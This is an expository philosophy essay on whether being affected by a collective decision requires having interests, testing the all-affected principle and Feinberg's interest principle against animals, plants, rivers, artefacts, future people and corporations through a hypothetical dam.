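# Whether being affected by a decision requires having interests: animals, plants, species, ecosystems, rivers, machines and the dead

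## What does the all-affected principle say?

The all-affected principle is the rule that everyone affected by a collective decision should have a part in making it. It belongs to democratic theory, the branch of political philosophy concerned with what makes a decision democratic. It descends from a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "what touches all must be approved by all", and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But as Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), he also acknowledged that it had awkward results. He found it hard to dismiss a friend in Latin America's half-joking suggestion that people in the friend's country should vote in United States elections, because those elections had such large consequences for them.

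Theorists who write "everyone" in this context nearly always mean people. The preface to Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, notes that they have spent much less time on which kinds of entity could qualify at all. But the wording doesn't limit the principle to people. A new dam changes the lives of trout as well as villagers, and it changes the river even more. The usual reason for excluding the river is that only a being with interests can be affected in the relevant sense. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a similar restriction for rights in 1974, called the interest principle. Whether the restriction holds for the all-affected principle is much less obvious than its popularity suggests.

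### A vote cannot choose its own voters

Suppose a regional council wants to dam a valley and decides to hold a vote. The dam would flood the village on the valley floor and supply electricity to a large town downstream. It would probably lose if only the villagers voted, but it would probably win if the whole region voted, because the town outnumbers the village. The choice of who can vote therefore largely determines the result.

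A democracy can't settle who gets to vote by holding an earlier vote on the question, because that vote also needs an electorate, as does any vote to choose that electorate, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that no procedure can solve it.

Existing borders don't settle who should have a say in a decision. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament. The Danes had hardly any say, though all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant and would have borne much of the burden of a serious accident.

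The regress is less serious than it looks because it depends on a questionable assumption, that a decision is democratic only if people also chose its rules democratically, and the rules for choosing those rules, and so on. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson 2021) describes a monarch who lays down fair and equal voting rules just before giving up power. The people then deliberate as equals and vote unanimously. As the paper suggests, their decision seems perfectly democratic even though nobody voted on the rules. But the example only shows that the electorate doesn't have to be chosen by a vote. Something still has to determine who belongs to it, and a monarch's decree isn't a reason for including one person and not another.

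The all-affected principle is supposed to supply the reason. Arrhenius thinks that theory and evidence should settle who is affected, just as they should settle what well-being consists in. Utilitarians do not choose an account of well-being by asking which one would maximise it. If he is right, we need an account of what being affected is before we can list who is affected.

The all-subjected principle, a well-known rival to the all-affected principle, includes in the electorate everyone whom the laws bind. It seems to exclude animals, since laws don't bind them, but it could include many more people than a familiar electorate does. Arrhenius points out that South African law binds every human being on Earth in one natural sense, because anyone who went to South Africa and broke it would face prosecution. He prefers to treat subjection to law as one of several ways of being affected.

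### Actually, probably or possibly affected

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, formulate the principle as the claim that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects that person's interests. This version leaves open whether the decision must actually affect those interests or whether a probable or possible effect is enough. It also leaves open whether all interests count or only weighty ones.

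Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, took up the first of these and reached a surprising answer. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the argument with two options, and it also applies to the valley. Suppose the council has money for one project. It can build the dam, which would affect only the villagers, or widen a road beyond the hills, which would affect only the people living along it.

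- Start with those *actually* affected. If the dam wins, that means the villagers. If the road wins, it means the people along the road. Nobody can hand out the ballots until somebody has counted them, so this version is incoherent.
- The natural repair is to include everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect. Now the villagers and the people along the road both vote, whichever option wins.
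- But there was nothing special about those two options. The money could also go to a school in another district, or to vaccines on another continent. Leaving these off the ballot is a decision too, and it has losers.
- So the electorate has to take in everybody whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect.

Goodin accepted the implication that, in principle, the right policy is to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and wanted institutions to come as close to it as possible.

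Many readers take the conclusion as a refutation of the premises. Lagerspetz objects more specifically that people adopted the all-affected principle to draw boundaries, and on Goodin's reading there would ideally be none. Aiming for the nearest workable alternative doesn't help either. If the whole world can't vote on the dam, it doesn't follow that the whole nation should, because whatever made a world vote a bad idea may also count against a national vote.

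The middle version of the principle includes those whose interests a decision will *probably* affect. Cruz (2018), in *The Case for Democratic Patients*, finds this the most promising of Goodin's three versions. Under it, a government planning a new public holiday need not consider the person who would have met the love of their life at work that day. But Cruz also notes that a modern state makes so many decisions that, over time, nearly every entity with interests will probably have some of them affected. If Cruz is right, the probability test excludes almost no entity with interests from the standing membership of a political community, so membership depends almost entirely on whether an entity has interests.

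Arrhenius thinks that Goodin's argument goes wrong much earlier, at the charge of incoherence. His example gives two groups, X and Y, and two policies, with numbers for how well each group does:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Group Y has 10 units at stake before the vote, even if policy 2 then wins and leaves it exactly where it was. On this reading, Y is affected, because being affected means having something at stake between the options. Who is affected then depends on the choice people face, not on its outcome, so voters can be identified in advance. People who would have had something at stake only in some *other* choice don't get a vote. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, also defends "actually affected" against Goodin, but uses the principle more narrowly, to identify those to whom a decision-maker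 owes a justification and those who should decide whether to form a political community in the first place.

Arrhenius seems right about coherence, but the worry about agendas remains. Someone chose to put the dam and the road on the ballot, and a person whose only hope was the school has nothing at stake in the choice between them. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, complains that most of the literature has concentrated on who belongs to the deciding body and neglected the question of which issues it should decide, which matters in this case.

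Arrhenius's repair also requires more of an entity than merely being changed. The numbers in the table measure how well things go *for* X and *for* Y, so an entity can have a column only if one outcome can be better for it than another.

Goodin also doubted that including too many does any harm. Suppose the dam matters to a thousand people, and a million others with nothing at stake vote as well. If people vote only from interest, the million have no reason to favour either side. About half a million will vote each way, so their votes cancel and the thousand decide. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on old prejudices, trivial or mistaken interests, and opinions about how their neighbours should live. His reply is stronger for something that can't vote for itself, such as a stone bridge. Somebody would have to speak for it, and if the bridge had nothing at stake, they would be expressing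 their own view about the dam, which wouldn't be random.

### Any interest, or only weighty ones

Robert Nozick gave the standard counterexample to the principle in 1974. Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will matter a great deal to all five, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius deals with this by varying the kind of say each person gets. The woman has a veto, and the suitors may plead their case, but she may ignore them.

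Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, instead counts only interests in self-determination and self-development, which are roughly interests in running one's own life and developing it. The suitors get no vote because an arranged outcome would override the woman's self-determination. A person's claim to be included also grows stronger the more a decision affects these interests. Warren argues that this avoids Goodin's worldwide electorate, because most decisions don't affect these interests for most people.

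It probably does dispose of it, but with a drawback. Self-determination and self-development describe what matters to human adults. A trout may have something at stake when its river becomes a reservoir, but it would probably fail a test based on those two values, without anyone having argued that it should. Lagerspetz is at least open about this. His own version of the principle covers only "competent adults", and he says he added the phrase to sweep aside controversies about children, animals, future generations and natural objects.

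The political philosopher Magaña, who defends applying the principle to animals, observes that most versions include some test of relevance like Warren's, and that applying such a test requires first-order moral reasoning about which interests matter. Magaña thinks this reasoning can be modest. Including mammals requires only one relevant interest that political decisions regularly affect, such as the interest in avoiding pain and suffering, and not a full theory of animal rights or of the worth of nature. Magaña concedes that the controversial moral questions are unavoidable for candidates whose interests are themselves in dispute.

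### The stakeholder list

Something has an *interest*, in the sense that matters here, if things can go better or worse for it. Cruz quotes an older distinction of Goodin's between what someone takes an interest in and what someone has an interest in. A villager has an interest in clean water even if she has never thought about it. Philosophers disagree about whether having an interest requires having a mind.

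*Sentience* is the capacity for experience, in particular for experiences that feel good or bad. *In Defence of Sentient Rights*, an essay on the constitutional-law site IACL-AIDC Blog, argues that sentient creatures have interests because they can experience their lives and so have a stake in how those lives go. The dispute is over whether anything that isn't sentient can have interests too.

A *stakeholder list* is the set of beings or things whose interests, or whose good, a decision procedure must take into account. Something can be on the list without having a vote. Cruz uses the term "democratic patients" for those who can't act politically but have interests that democratic decisions affect. Cruz argues that they're owed fair consideration, perhaps through proxies, but fair consideration doesn't guarantee that a decision will favor them.

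Some democratic theorists think this weakens the principle too much. The chapter *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* gives the example of a benevolent monarch who weighs his subjects' interests and even allows them advocates. The subjects still have no power, so the arrangement isn't democratic. This is a fair objection to calling such consideration democracy, but decision-makers might still owe the trout consideration, whatever we call it.

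The list also doesn't specify how much weight each member gets. Angell and Huseby want a vote to carry more weight the more the decision affects the voter. Goodin, writing with Ana Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. We can apply either proposal only if we already know who gets any weight. We also need to know who the members are before we can decide who should speak for those who can't. Membership is therefore the first question, and it is hard enough to consider separately.

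So, back to the valley. Besides the people of the town, the candidates for the list are these:

- a villager whose house stands below the future waterline
- a trout that swims up the river to spawn
- a crayfish under the stones of the riverbed
- a willow on the bank
- a species of mussel found in this river and nowhere else (the species, as distinct from any one mussel)
- the river itself, with its ecosystem
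- an old stone bridge
- the automatic controller of an old weir, a device that raises and lowers a gate to hold the water at a set level
- a landowner, now dead, who left a meadow in trust so that it would stay a meadow

The dam would change all of these except perhaps the dead landowner, since it may be impossible for anything to change a dead person.

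## Is being changed by a decision the same as being affected by it?

*Causal affectedness* is being changed in any way by a decision or its results. If this were all that being affected meant, nearly everything in the valley would be on the stakeholder list. An *affected interest* is an interest that a decision advances or sets back. The two often occur together, as they do for the villager whose house is submerged, but each can occur without the other.

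The builders lift a boulder out of the riverbed and drop it into the embankment, chipping it on the way. It is now drier, slightly smaller and in a different place, but none of this is better or worse for the boulder. An angler who used to stand on it may be sorry, but that interest belongs to the angler.

Suppose a villager emigrated years ago but still owns a field above the waterline. The council passes a resolution giving the field to the power company. She doesn't hear about it, and nothing happens to her body or mind. Yet she has lost something she could have sold or come home to, and most people would say she should have had a chance to object.

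Suppose she never finds out. On a theory of well-being that counts only experiences, her life goes no worse. The example therefore assumes that a person's interests can reach beyond her experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* makes room for this. If well-being has a subjective component, remote future people can't change the well-being of anyone alive now, but they might still set back interests that living people have in what happens after their deaths. (Whether the dead themselves can still have interests is a harder question.)

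One could say that the emigrant did change, because she stopped being an owner. Every new law likewise changes the legal position of a government's subjects, but Lagerspetz thinks this affects them only in a tautological sense. As a middle-aged academic with little property, he can neither obey nor disobey many of Finland's laws. If a change in a thing's relations to other things also counts as being changed, the causal reading becomes absurdly wide. Building a dam would affect every stone on Earth, because each would then be on a planet with one more dam.

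Decisions to do nothing are also hard to explain on the causal reading. If the council rejects the dam, the town has as much electricity as before. Lagerspetz points out that, on standard approaches, non-events aren't links in causal chains, so it is hard to say that the rejection changed anybody. But the town had a great deal at stake. We find out whether a decision affects an interest by comparing how the interest's owner fares under different options, whereas we find out whether something has changed by comparing it before and after.

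### Stones and air currents

The usual reason for preferring the interest reading is that the causal reading includes too much:

1. The principle should tell a decision-maker whom to include and whom to leave out.
2. On the causal reading, it includes everything that the decision changes.
3. Any decision changes an enormous number of things. The dam would shift gravel and alter the breeze over the water. Even the council's debate warms the air in the room.
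4. So every list would consist almost entirely of stones, water and air, and the principle would no longer select anyone.
5. We should therefore read "affected" more narrowly, as "having interests that the decision affects".

The length of the list can't be the real problem, because counting only those with interests also produces a long one. Goodin accepted a nearly worldwide electorate when he extended the principle to everyone possibly affected. According to a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, even conservative estimates put the number of wild animals in the trillions. If political influence were proportional to numbers, animals would dominate, and their representatives could routinely block housing, transport and even public health measures.

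The better objection to listing a stone among the things affected by a decision is that doing so gives nobody anything to do. If a trout is listed, a council considering a dam can ask whether the dam would be bad for the trout, how bad, and whether a fish ladder would help. It can't ask such questions about a stone or a current of air, because no outcome counts as treating either one well.

This version of the argument seems sound, but it supports less than people often want it to. It excludes things for which nothing can be better or worse. It doesn't show that only sentient beings can be affected, since a willow at least appears to do well or badly. There could also be other reasons to give something a representative. Someone could think a mountain deserves one because it is valuable, without thinking that anything is good *for* the mountain.

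### A definition or a moral premise?

Ordinary English doesn't support defining "affected" as having an interest at stake, so the word's meaning alone doesn't show that being affected requires interests. People correctly say that frost affects concrete and that a drought affects a river. Phrases like "the affected parties" do suggest interests, but that suggestion probably comes from the word "parties".

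Angell and Huseby, like Goodin, put interests into the wording of the principle. They are entitled to, but someone who wants to include the river can reply that this is a different principle from the one that covers "everyone affected".

Arrhenius takes being affected to mean having something at stake between the options, and he is more explicit about where the restriction comes from. On his account, we build a measure of what is at stake by consulting our considered judgements about which effects matter enough to give someone a say. His example is nosy preferences, such as those of a man so disgusted by what his neighbour reads that his own well-being seriously suffers. The man has something at stake, yet it still seems that he should have no power over his neighbour's reading. We exclude him on moral grounds that no definition of "affected" would supply.

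Arrhenius treats subjection to law as a way of being affected, so he uses a different measure, which is how far the law binds a person. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) proposes a deliberately pluralistic version of the principle that is flexible about which kinds of effect trigger a right to participate. If the same principle can use several measures, its wording doesn't determine which one applies.

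So the restriction to interests is a moral premise, and it has to be defended by the principle's purpose. Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, offers one such defence, from the nineteenth-century philosopher James Mill. Mill thought that good government requires rulers and ruled to have the same interests, because rulers otherwise serve themselves. If the purpose of democracy is to make rulers take account of interests, it makes sense that only beings with interests qualify. Mill was thinking of people, and he excluded women from the vote because he thought their husbands' or fathers' interests already included theirs. Vink rejects that exclusion and extends the rest of the theory to animals, since Mill held that happiness consists of pleasures and pains.

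A different purpose would give a different restriction. Lagerspetz thinks the principle rests on the value of self-government. On that view a trout has no more claim than a boulder, because neither can govern itself.

### Only sentient beings

The political philosopher Robert Garner applied the principle to animals in a 2016 chapter, which Vink discusses. He argued that animals are members of the political community because political decisions affect their interests. To limit membership, he considered also requiring sentience, because only sentient beings can be aware of how collective decisions affect their interests. Magaña lists Garner's 2017 work among the replies to the charge that the principle includes too many.

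Garner's reason excludes too many beings if we take it literally. A trout can suffer in a warm, stagnant reservoir, but it presumably doesn't know that a council decision harmed its interests. The emigrant who never hears about her field doesn't know either. Garner probably means that the being must be able to experience *something*, in which case both the trout and the emigrant qualify. But a critic can still ask why a being with interests should need to experience anything to count.

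Vink avoids this question by building sentience into the definition of an interest, following the political philosopher Alasdair Cochrane. A sentient being has well-being because it experiences its life, which can go better or worse for it, so it has an interest in keeping or improving that well-being. Plants and objects have only a condition, which can improve or deteriorate. Watering a tree improves its condition, and pouring water over Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* worsens the painting's, but neither affects an interest. Vink therefore leaves trees, mountains and the painting out of the political community. People can still argue about whether to fell a tree, as about any other political subject, but nobody has to consider the tree for its own sake.

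The two approaches produce the same list but need different defences. Anyone who treats sentience as an extra condition, as Garner did, has to explain why interests alone aren't enough. If sentience is instead part of what an interest is, as Vink holds, a defender has to show that the tree and the painting are alike, and that watering a tree does nothing *for* the tree.

Magaña's argument from mammals' interest in avoiding pain is more modest than either, since it doesn't require anything else to have that interest to be included. In an Irish Times interview, *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?* (2024), he suggested starting with the "higher mammals", on which people largely agree, and keeping the discussion open about ants, spiders and lobsters.

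### Rocks, water, air and ice

The Planetary Democrats, a political association based in Hamburg, seem at first to accept what the over-inclusion argument treats as absurd. Their *Political Representation of Nature* (2024, updated February 2026) proposes a Planetary Parliament of 400 seats, with 50 each for plants, fungi, animals, microorganisms, rocks, waters, the atmosphere and ice. Half of the members would be citizens of the world drawn by lot, and voters would elect experts to the other half. The association appeals directly to the all-affected principle, arguing that nature ought to have a part in making political decisions because they often have an impact on its integrity.

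Other parts of the proposal don't fit the causal reading, although this part sounds like it. The Planetary Democrats think that some laws, such as those on labour standards or education, affect only human beings, and they would leave these to a separate assembly. On the causal reading there are no such laws, since even an education law can lead to building schools, which moves rock. The Planetary Democrats would also give no separate seats to the technosphere, meaning the things people have made, which they regard as a modified part of nature. The valley's stone bridge would get no representatives of its own, although the dam would change it as much as any boulder.

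They rely on a much wider idea of interests. Representatives would have to work out the "needs and requirements" of whatever they represent, and would swear to act solely in its interests. The association says we already know that cutting down a forest or discharging toxins into a river isn't in nature's interests. It adds that we can derive effective protection merely by assuming that all natural beings have intrinsic value and a right to exist.

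Having needs is different from having intrinsic value. It is fairly easy to say what a forest needs, but much harder to say what ice needs. When a glacier melts, the ice loses what the waters gain, and the proposal gives each of them 50 seats. Intrinsic value might explain why the glacier should stay, but a painting can also be valuable without having anything at stake, so the proposal still needs a reason why valuable things should be represented.

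The Planetary Democrats offer an argument against making representation depend on mental capacities. Suppose humans discovered that the Earth lay within the territory of a superior species from another star. We would insist on a voice despite our inferiority, so a ranking of abilities can't decide who gets one. That seems right, and it supports representing the trout but not the rocks, because the humans in the story have a lot to lose.

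### People who would not otherwise exist

A being can have interests and still, on one view, escape being affected by a decision that shapes its whole life. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* (2007), wanted to rescue the all-affected principle from a simple objection. Everyone affected should take part, our political decisions affect future people, and future people can't take part, so the principle demands the impossible. Tännsjö denies that our decisions affect them, at least beyond the next few generations. He divides future people into three groups:

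- *Necessary people* will exist whichever way a decision goes. We can affect them, but for major political decisions there are hardly any after a couple of generations. Tännsjö takes the reason from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after three centuries it has probably changed who everyone in the community is.
- *Actual people* will in fact exist because of what we and later people decide. Had we decided otherwise, they wouldn't have had better or worse lives. Other people would have lived instead.
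- *Merely possible people* would have existed if we had chosen differently. They never will, so there is nobody to affect.

The dam would displace the valley's villagers, who would move to the town, meet different people and have different children. After a few centuries, everyone in the region would be someone who would not have existed without the dam.

When Tännsjö presented the paper, people objected that future generations, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not being left dangerous nuclear waste. He replies that they have no such common interest, because anyone whose life is worth living, even if it is a poor one, owes that life to the policy that left the waste. He thinks leaving it may well be wrong, but not because it wrongs anyone in particular. He concludes that present voters should try to find the morally correct policy instead of looking for a way to represent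 the unborn.

On the causal reading, Tännsjö's conclusion would be plainly false, because a decision that brings someone into existence has about as large an effect on them as any decision could. His argument works only if affecting someone means making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A chapter by Arrhenius in Bowman's collection shows that the argument is open to attack because it depends on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Arrhenius imagines that each possible future person has a guardian angel, who votes for whatever is best for that person. The vote's weight is the difference between how well the person fares under the two options. If the person exists under only one option, and existence can be better or worse than non-existence, the weight is the size of her welfare under that option, whether positive or negative.

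Suppose two policies lead to entirely different populations, and no one alive now has anything at stake:

| | People | Welfare of each | Total votes if existence can be better than non-existence | Total votes if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 billion | 0 |

If existing can be better for a person than never existing, the future people have a stake, and Tännsjö's argument fails. But then policy B wins, although its people have lives barely worth living. Each person's stake counts towards the policy under which they fare better, in proportion to the difference, so the policy with the greater total welfare always wins, as total utilitarianism recommends. Parfit named this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö had reached much the same result with imaginary representatives. He doesn't find it repugnant,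 but he thinks the device is too fanciful to count as democracy.

If existence can't be better or worse for a person, the angels of people who exist under only one policy are indifferent, so present people and the few future people who will exist either way decide everything. Tännsjö's argument survives, but the same assumption implies that a policy that filled the distant future with miserable people would affect none of them, because they would otherwise never have lived.

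*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, by Pummer, tries to avoid both results while still grounding reasons in the points of view of particular individuals. On his view, the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in a life never requires us to create it. Parfit argues that we can also judge the outcomes themselves. He thinks most of us would believe it better if the people who exist are those whose lives are more worth living, even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. That judgment would give the council a reason to care about the distant future without putting anyone from it on the list.

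The problem arises much sooner for animals than for people. Trout usually breed within a few years of hatching, and a dam changes which fish meet and when they spawn. Within a couple of decades, almost none of the trout in the river would have existed without the dam. If Tännsjö is right, the dam affects only the trout alive around the time its gates close, not later generations. The river itself would exist either way, so this problem doesn't prevent us from comparing how it fares with and without the dam, provided that a river can fare well or badly at all.

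## Why did Feinberg hold that only beings with interests can be represented?

The interest principle comes from Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He wanted to show that it makes sense to say future generations have rights against us, so he had to work out which kinds of thing can have rights at all. Normal adults can and rocks can't, and he thought that calling a rock unworthy of rights makes no more sense than calling it worthy. Infants, animals, trees and others fall between these cases. He started with animals because philosophers had already argued about them most.

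Feinberg was asking which beings it makes sense to describe as having rights. He treated whether any trout actually has a right as a separate, moral question.

The view that only beings with interests can have rights predates Feinberg. In *The Moral Basis of Vegetarianism* (1975), the philosopher Tom Regan says that Leonard Nelson was, as far as he knew, the first to hold it, and that Nelson counted animals among those beings.

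### Speaking for an animal

Nearly everyone agrees that we should be kind to animals. But we can have duties about a thing without owing them to it, as a gardener may have duties about a lawn. The law professor Louis Schwartz explained laws against animal cruelty this way, saying they protect the feelings of people who can't bear to see someone torture a dog. Feinberg found this contrived, because people would hardly have such feelings unless they already believed the dog deserved protection for its own sake.

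A dog's inability to claim rights doesn't show that it has none. It can't go to court or understand when someone has wronged it, but neither can a baby, as the philosopher W. D. Lamont had pointed out, and courts enforce babies' legal rights through proxies. People also leave money in trust for their pets, and if a trustee embezzles it, a lawyer could press the animal's claim in much the same way as a baby's.

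A cat can't have a representative who merely passes on instructions, because it gives none. But a trustee or a lawyer may act entirely on professional judgement while the client does nothing. Human clients can usually hire their lawyers, dismiss them, or decide to waive a right, and a cat can do none of these. Even so, courts sometimes impose lawyers on defendants who don't want them, and small children have lawyers they could never have agreed to hire. Feinberg concluded that the idea of speaking for an animal without its consent is coherent, even if doing so may be unwise.

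The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had a different objection, which he made in a 1965 paper called "Rights". As Feinberg reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

1. Anything that has rights must be able to claim them, either itself or through a representative.
2. Animals can't claim rights themselves, so they would need representatives.
3. Representation is always representation of interests.
4. Animals have no interests.
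5. So nobody can represent animals, and they have no rights.

Feinberg accepted everything here except step 4. He argued that the trustee of a dog's inheritance looks out for the dog's interests, rather than just keeping the dog in good condition. Many of the higher animals have appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, and their welfare consists in satisfying these together.

Step 4 seems the weakest. McCloskey denied that animals have interests, and Regan complained that he could see no reason given for this. One possible reason is that animals can't speak. But in the part of his essay titled *Do Animals Have a Right to Life?* (1975), Regan replies that infants have interests before they learn a language, and that animals visibly prefer some things to others and pursue goals.

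By 1979 McCloskey was using another test for rights, which required an actual or potential capacity for moral judgement and moral self-determination. Animal Ethics' *H. J. McCloskey on Animal Rights* (2010) reproduces the passage. He thought that chimpanzees fell well short of this, but that further research might show that whales and dolphins had the capacity, so perhaps people should treat them as having rights in the meantime. Under this test, the trout would have no rights even if it has interests.

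### The Taj Mahal

Step 3 is the part of McCloskey's argument that Feinberg wanted to keep, and he defended it by asking why "mere things" can't have rights. His examples are a beautiful natural wilderness and the Taj Mahal. Both would decay if people neglected them, and people would lose something of great value, so someone may even have the job of looking after them. But we can't help or hurt the Taj Mahal. Its custodians repair it for the nation's pride and for lovers of art, not for its own sake.

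The same is true of the valley's stone bridge. An engineer may have a duty to keep it standing, and the council may owe the villagers a duty not to flood it, but neither owes anything to the bridge itself.

Feinberg held that mere things have no good of their own because they have no "conative life", meaning that they don't want, strive for or tend toward anything. He thought interests are somehow made out of wanting, striving and tending, so a thing that does none of these has no interests, and without interests it has no good for anyone to promote.

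Feinberg derived from this the interest principle, which holds that a being can have rights if and only if it has, or can have, interests. He gave two reasons for it.

- *Representation.* Anything that has rights must be capable of being represented, and nobody can represent a being that has no interests. There is no "behalf" to act on.
- *Benefit.* Anything that has rights must be capable of benefiting in its own person, and nothing can benefit or harm a being without interests. It has no "sake" to act for.

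The representation reason depends on McCloskey's idea that having a right requires being able to claim it, if only through someone else. The benefit reason doesn't depend on that idea, and it seems more basic. The natural explanation for why nobody can speak on the bridge's behalf is that nothing would be good or bad for it.

But both reasons depend on what an interest is. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that a person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. He admits that this definition is, strictly speaking, circular. If an interest is just a stake, the benefit reason is close to a truism, that whatever can't gain or lose can't be benefited or harmed. If an interest has to be made out of desires, the benefit reason makes the much bolder claim that nothing can go well or badly for a being without desires.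 The willow helps us choose between these readings because it has a stake but no desires, while the bridge has neither.

A being that passes the test has rights only if we also ought to treat it well for its own sake, as something we owe it. Feinberg suspected that most people believe this about some animals and hesitate to talk of rights only because the concept confuses them. But he wrote that we can consistently treat animals as mere pests, and that with most of them, especially the lower orders, we have no choice. He also thought it implausible to give individual animals a right to life like a human being's.

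### What a car needs and what a child needs

Plants look like a hard case for the interest principle because we say they need things. Feinberg replied that "A needs X" has two meanings.

A *functional need* is something A must have to reach a goal or perform a function. A car needs petrol and oil in this sense, but this doesn't imply that running is good for the car, and an empty tank doesn't harm it. A *welfare need* is something that is good for A, so that A suffers harm without it, as a child does without a meal. Our sympathy reflects this difference. We feel sorry for a child who needs a meal, but if John's walls need painting, we may feel sorry for John or blame him, and we don't feel sorry for the walls.

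Anything can have functional needs, but only welfare needs imply interests, because only they involve something being good or bad for the one in need.

A willow needs light and water to grow and survive. Feinberg treated these as functional needs and added that human interests assign plants their functions. That may be true of a hedge, but it's hard to believe of a willow that seeded itself on the riverbank and was taking up water before anyone had a use for it. He could drop the remark about human interests and say that light merely keeps the willow growing, as petrol keeps a car running. But that assumes the willow's needs are merely functional, which is the point in question. The distinction between kinds of need shows that we can't infer interests from the word "need", but not that a plant's needs are like a car's and unlike a child's.

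Feinberg made a similar point about "flourishing". When gardeners pinch the dead flowers off a bush before it sets seed, the bush produces more flowers. We say that it is flourishing, although the gardener keeps frustrating the bush's tendency to reproduce. Feinberg inferred that what thrives is our interest in flowers, and that this is true even when a plant's tendencies happen to suit us.

The bush is a good example, but weeds are a problem for it, because people say that weeds flourish too, even though nobody's interests are thriving then. In a footnote, Feinberg dismissed such talk as irony or an animistic metaphor that pictures the weeds as prosperous businessmen. That isn't very convincing, since a botanist who reports that knotweed is flourishing on a railway embankment is probably not being ironic. The example also relies on the bush having tendencies of its own that a gardener can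 frustrate, and the Taj Mahal has none.

### Two accounts of what interests are made of

Feinberg explained why mere things have no interests by listing what they lack: conscious wishes, desires and hopes; urges and impulses; unconscious drives, aims and goals; and "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". The willow plainly has a direction of growth, so if interests are made of the things on this list, it has some of what makes up an interest.

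A few pages later he required much more. An interest, he wrote, "presupposes at least rudimentary cognitive equipment". The argument has three steps:

1. Interests are made out of desires and aims.
2. Desires and aims require something like belief. A creature that wants X as a way of getting Y must believe, or at least dimly expect, that X will bring Y. If a creature simply came into existence "wound up" to pursue Y, with no beliefs involved, we wouldn't call that a desire.
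3. So mindless creatures have no interests, and a law that protects trees can only be protecting the interests that people have in them.

Feinberg admitted that trees aren't mere things. They grow according to the laws of their own nature, and he noted that Aristotle and Aquinas thought they had natural ends. But he no longer considered this a reason to think that trees have interests.

The two passages can be reconciled if directions of growth contribute to interests only in creatures that also have beliefs. But then it's odd that Feinberg mentions growth to explain why the Taj Mahal has no interests, since its lack of beliefs would be enough. He also kept the list in the expanded version of the essay, *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations*, which suggests it wasn't a slip.

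He also found it hard to keep to the stricter requirement. A newborn baby, he thought, may for its first few hours lack even the rudimentary intellectual equipment that interests require. He relied mainly on the interests the baby will soon have, which proxies can protect in advance. But he also said that a newborn's capacity to feel pain may be enough by itself to give it an interest and a right. That makes three possible tests, and the valley's candidates do differently on each:

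| | Has a direction of growth | Can feel pain | Has beliefs or expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone bridge | no | no | no |
| Willow | yes | presumably not | presumably not |
| Newborn baby | yes | yes | perhaps not yet |
| Trout | yes | probably | arguably |

If a direction of growth is enough to give the willow interests, the willow is a stakeholder and the council has to count its drowning as a loss to the willow. If interests require feeling or belief, the council should consider only how the tree matters to the villagers and to any animals that use it.

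Feinberg wrote that everyone agreed plants couldn't have rights, but some writers do attribute interests to them. Sagoff, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, notes that the legal scholar Christopher Stone was willing to speak of his lawn's interest in being watered. Attfield, in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, holds that anything with a capacity for health has interests, whether or not it has preferences, and that living things have this capacity while artefacts don't.

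Feinberg's later work gives this view some support, but less than it seems to. *Harm and Self-Interest* counts health among a person's interests even if the person doesn't want it, so not every interest is the object of a desire. But Feinberg explains such interests as indispensable means to a person's further goals, whatever those are, and a willow presumably has none. He also denies that becoming a better person is in the interest of someone who has no wish to be one. Such a person can be wicked and still well off. Someone who accepts this might similarly say that a tall, healthy willow can be an excellent tree without anything going well for it.

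The essay doesn't settle which test is right. Feinberg asserted, without arguing for it, that interests consist only of desires. If they do, a being must have beliefs to have interests.

### Corporations

A state has no beliefs or desires of its own, yet we say that it has a right to collect taxes. This looks like a counterexample to the interest principle. Feinberg answered that an institution has a charter or constitution, offices, and people who carry out its rules. When it has a duty, some particular human being has to do something. When it has a right to taxes, certain officials have a right to demand the money. The United States is therefore no "superperson". It has corporate interests, but we can analyse them into the interests of its flesh-and-blood members. (He didn't extend this treatment to a species, which has no charter and no officers.)

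The power company that wants the dam would get onto the stakeholder list in the same way. Its interest in the dam would be shorthand for what its shareholders, staff and others stand to gain. If the council has already counted these people, it shouldn't count the company as well.

The analysis works less well when an institution outlives its members. A university may have an interest in protecting an endowment that will mostly benefit students who aren't born yet, and it could pursue that interest at the expense of all its current members. Feinberg could include future members, since he thinks their interests already have a claim on us, but then "the interests of its members" would cover people who have never joined.

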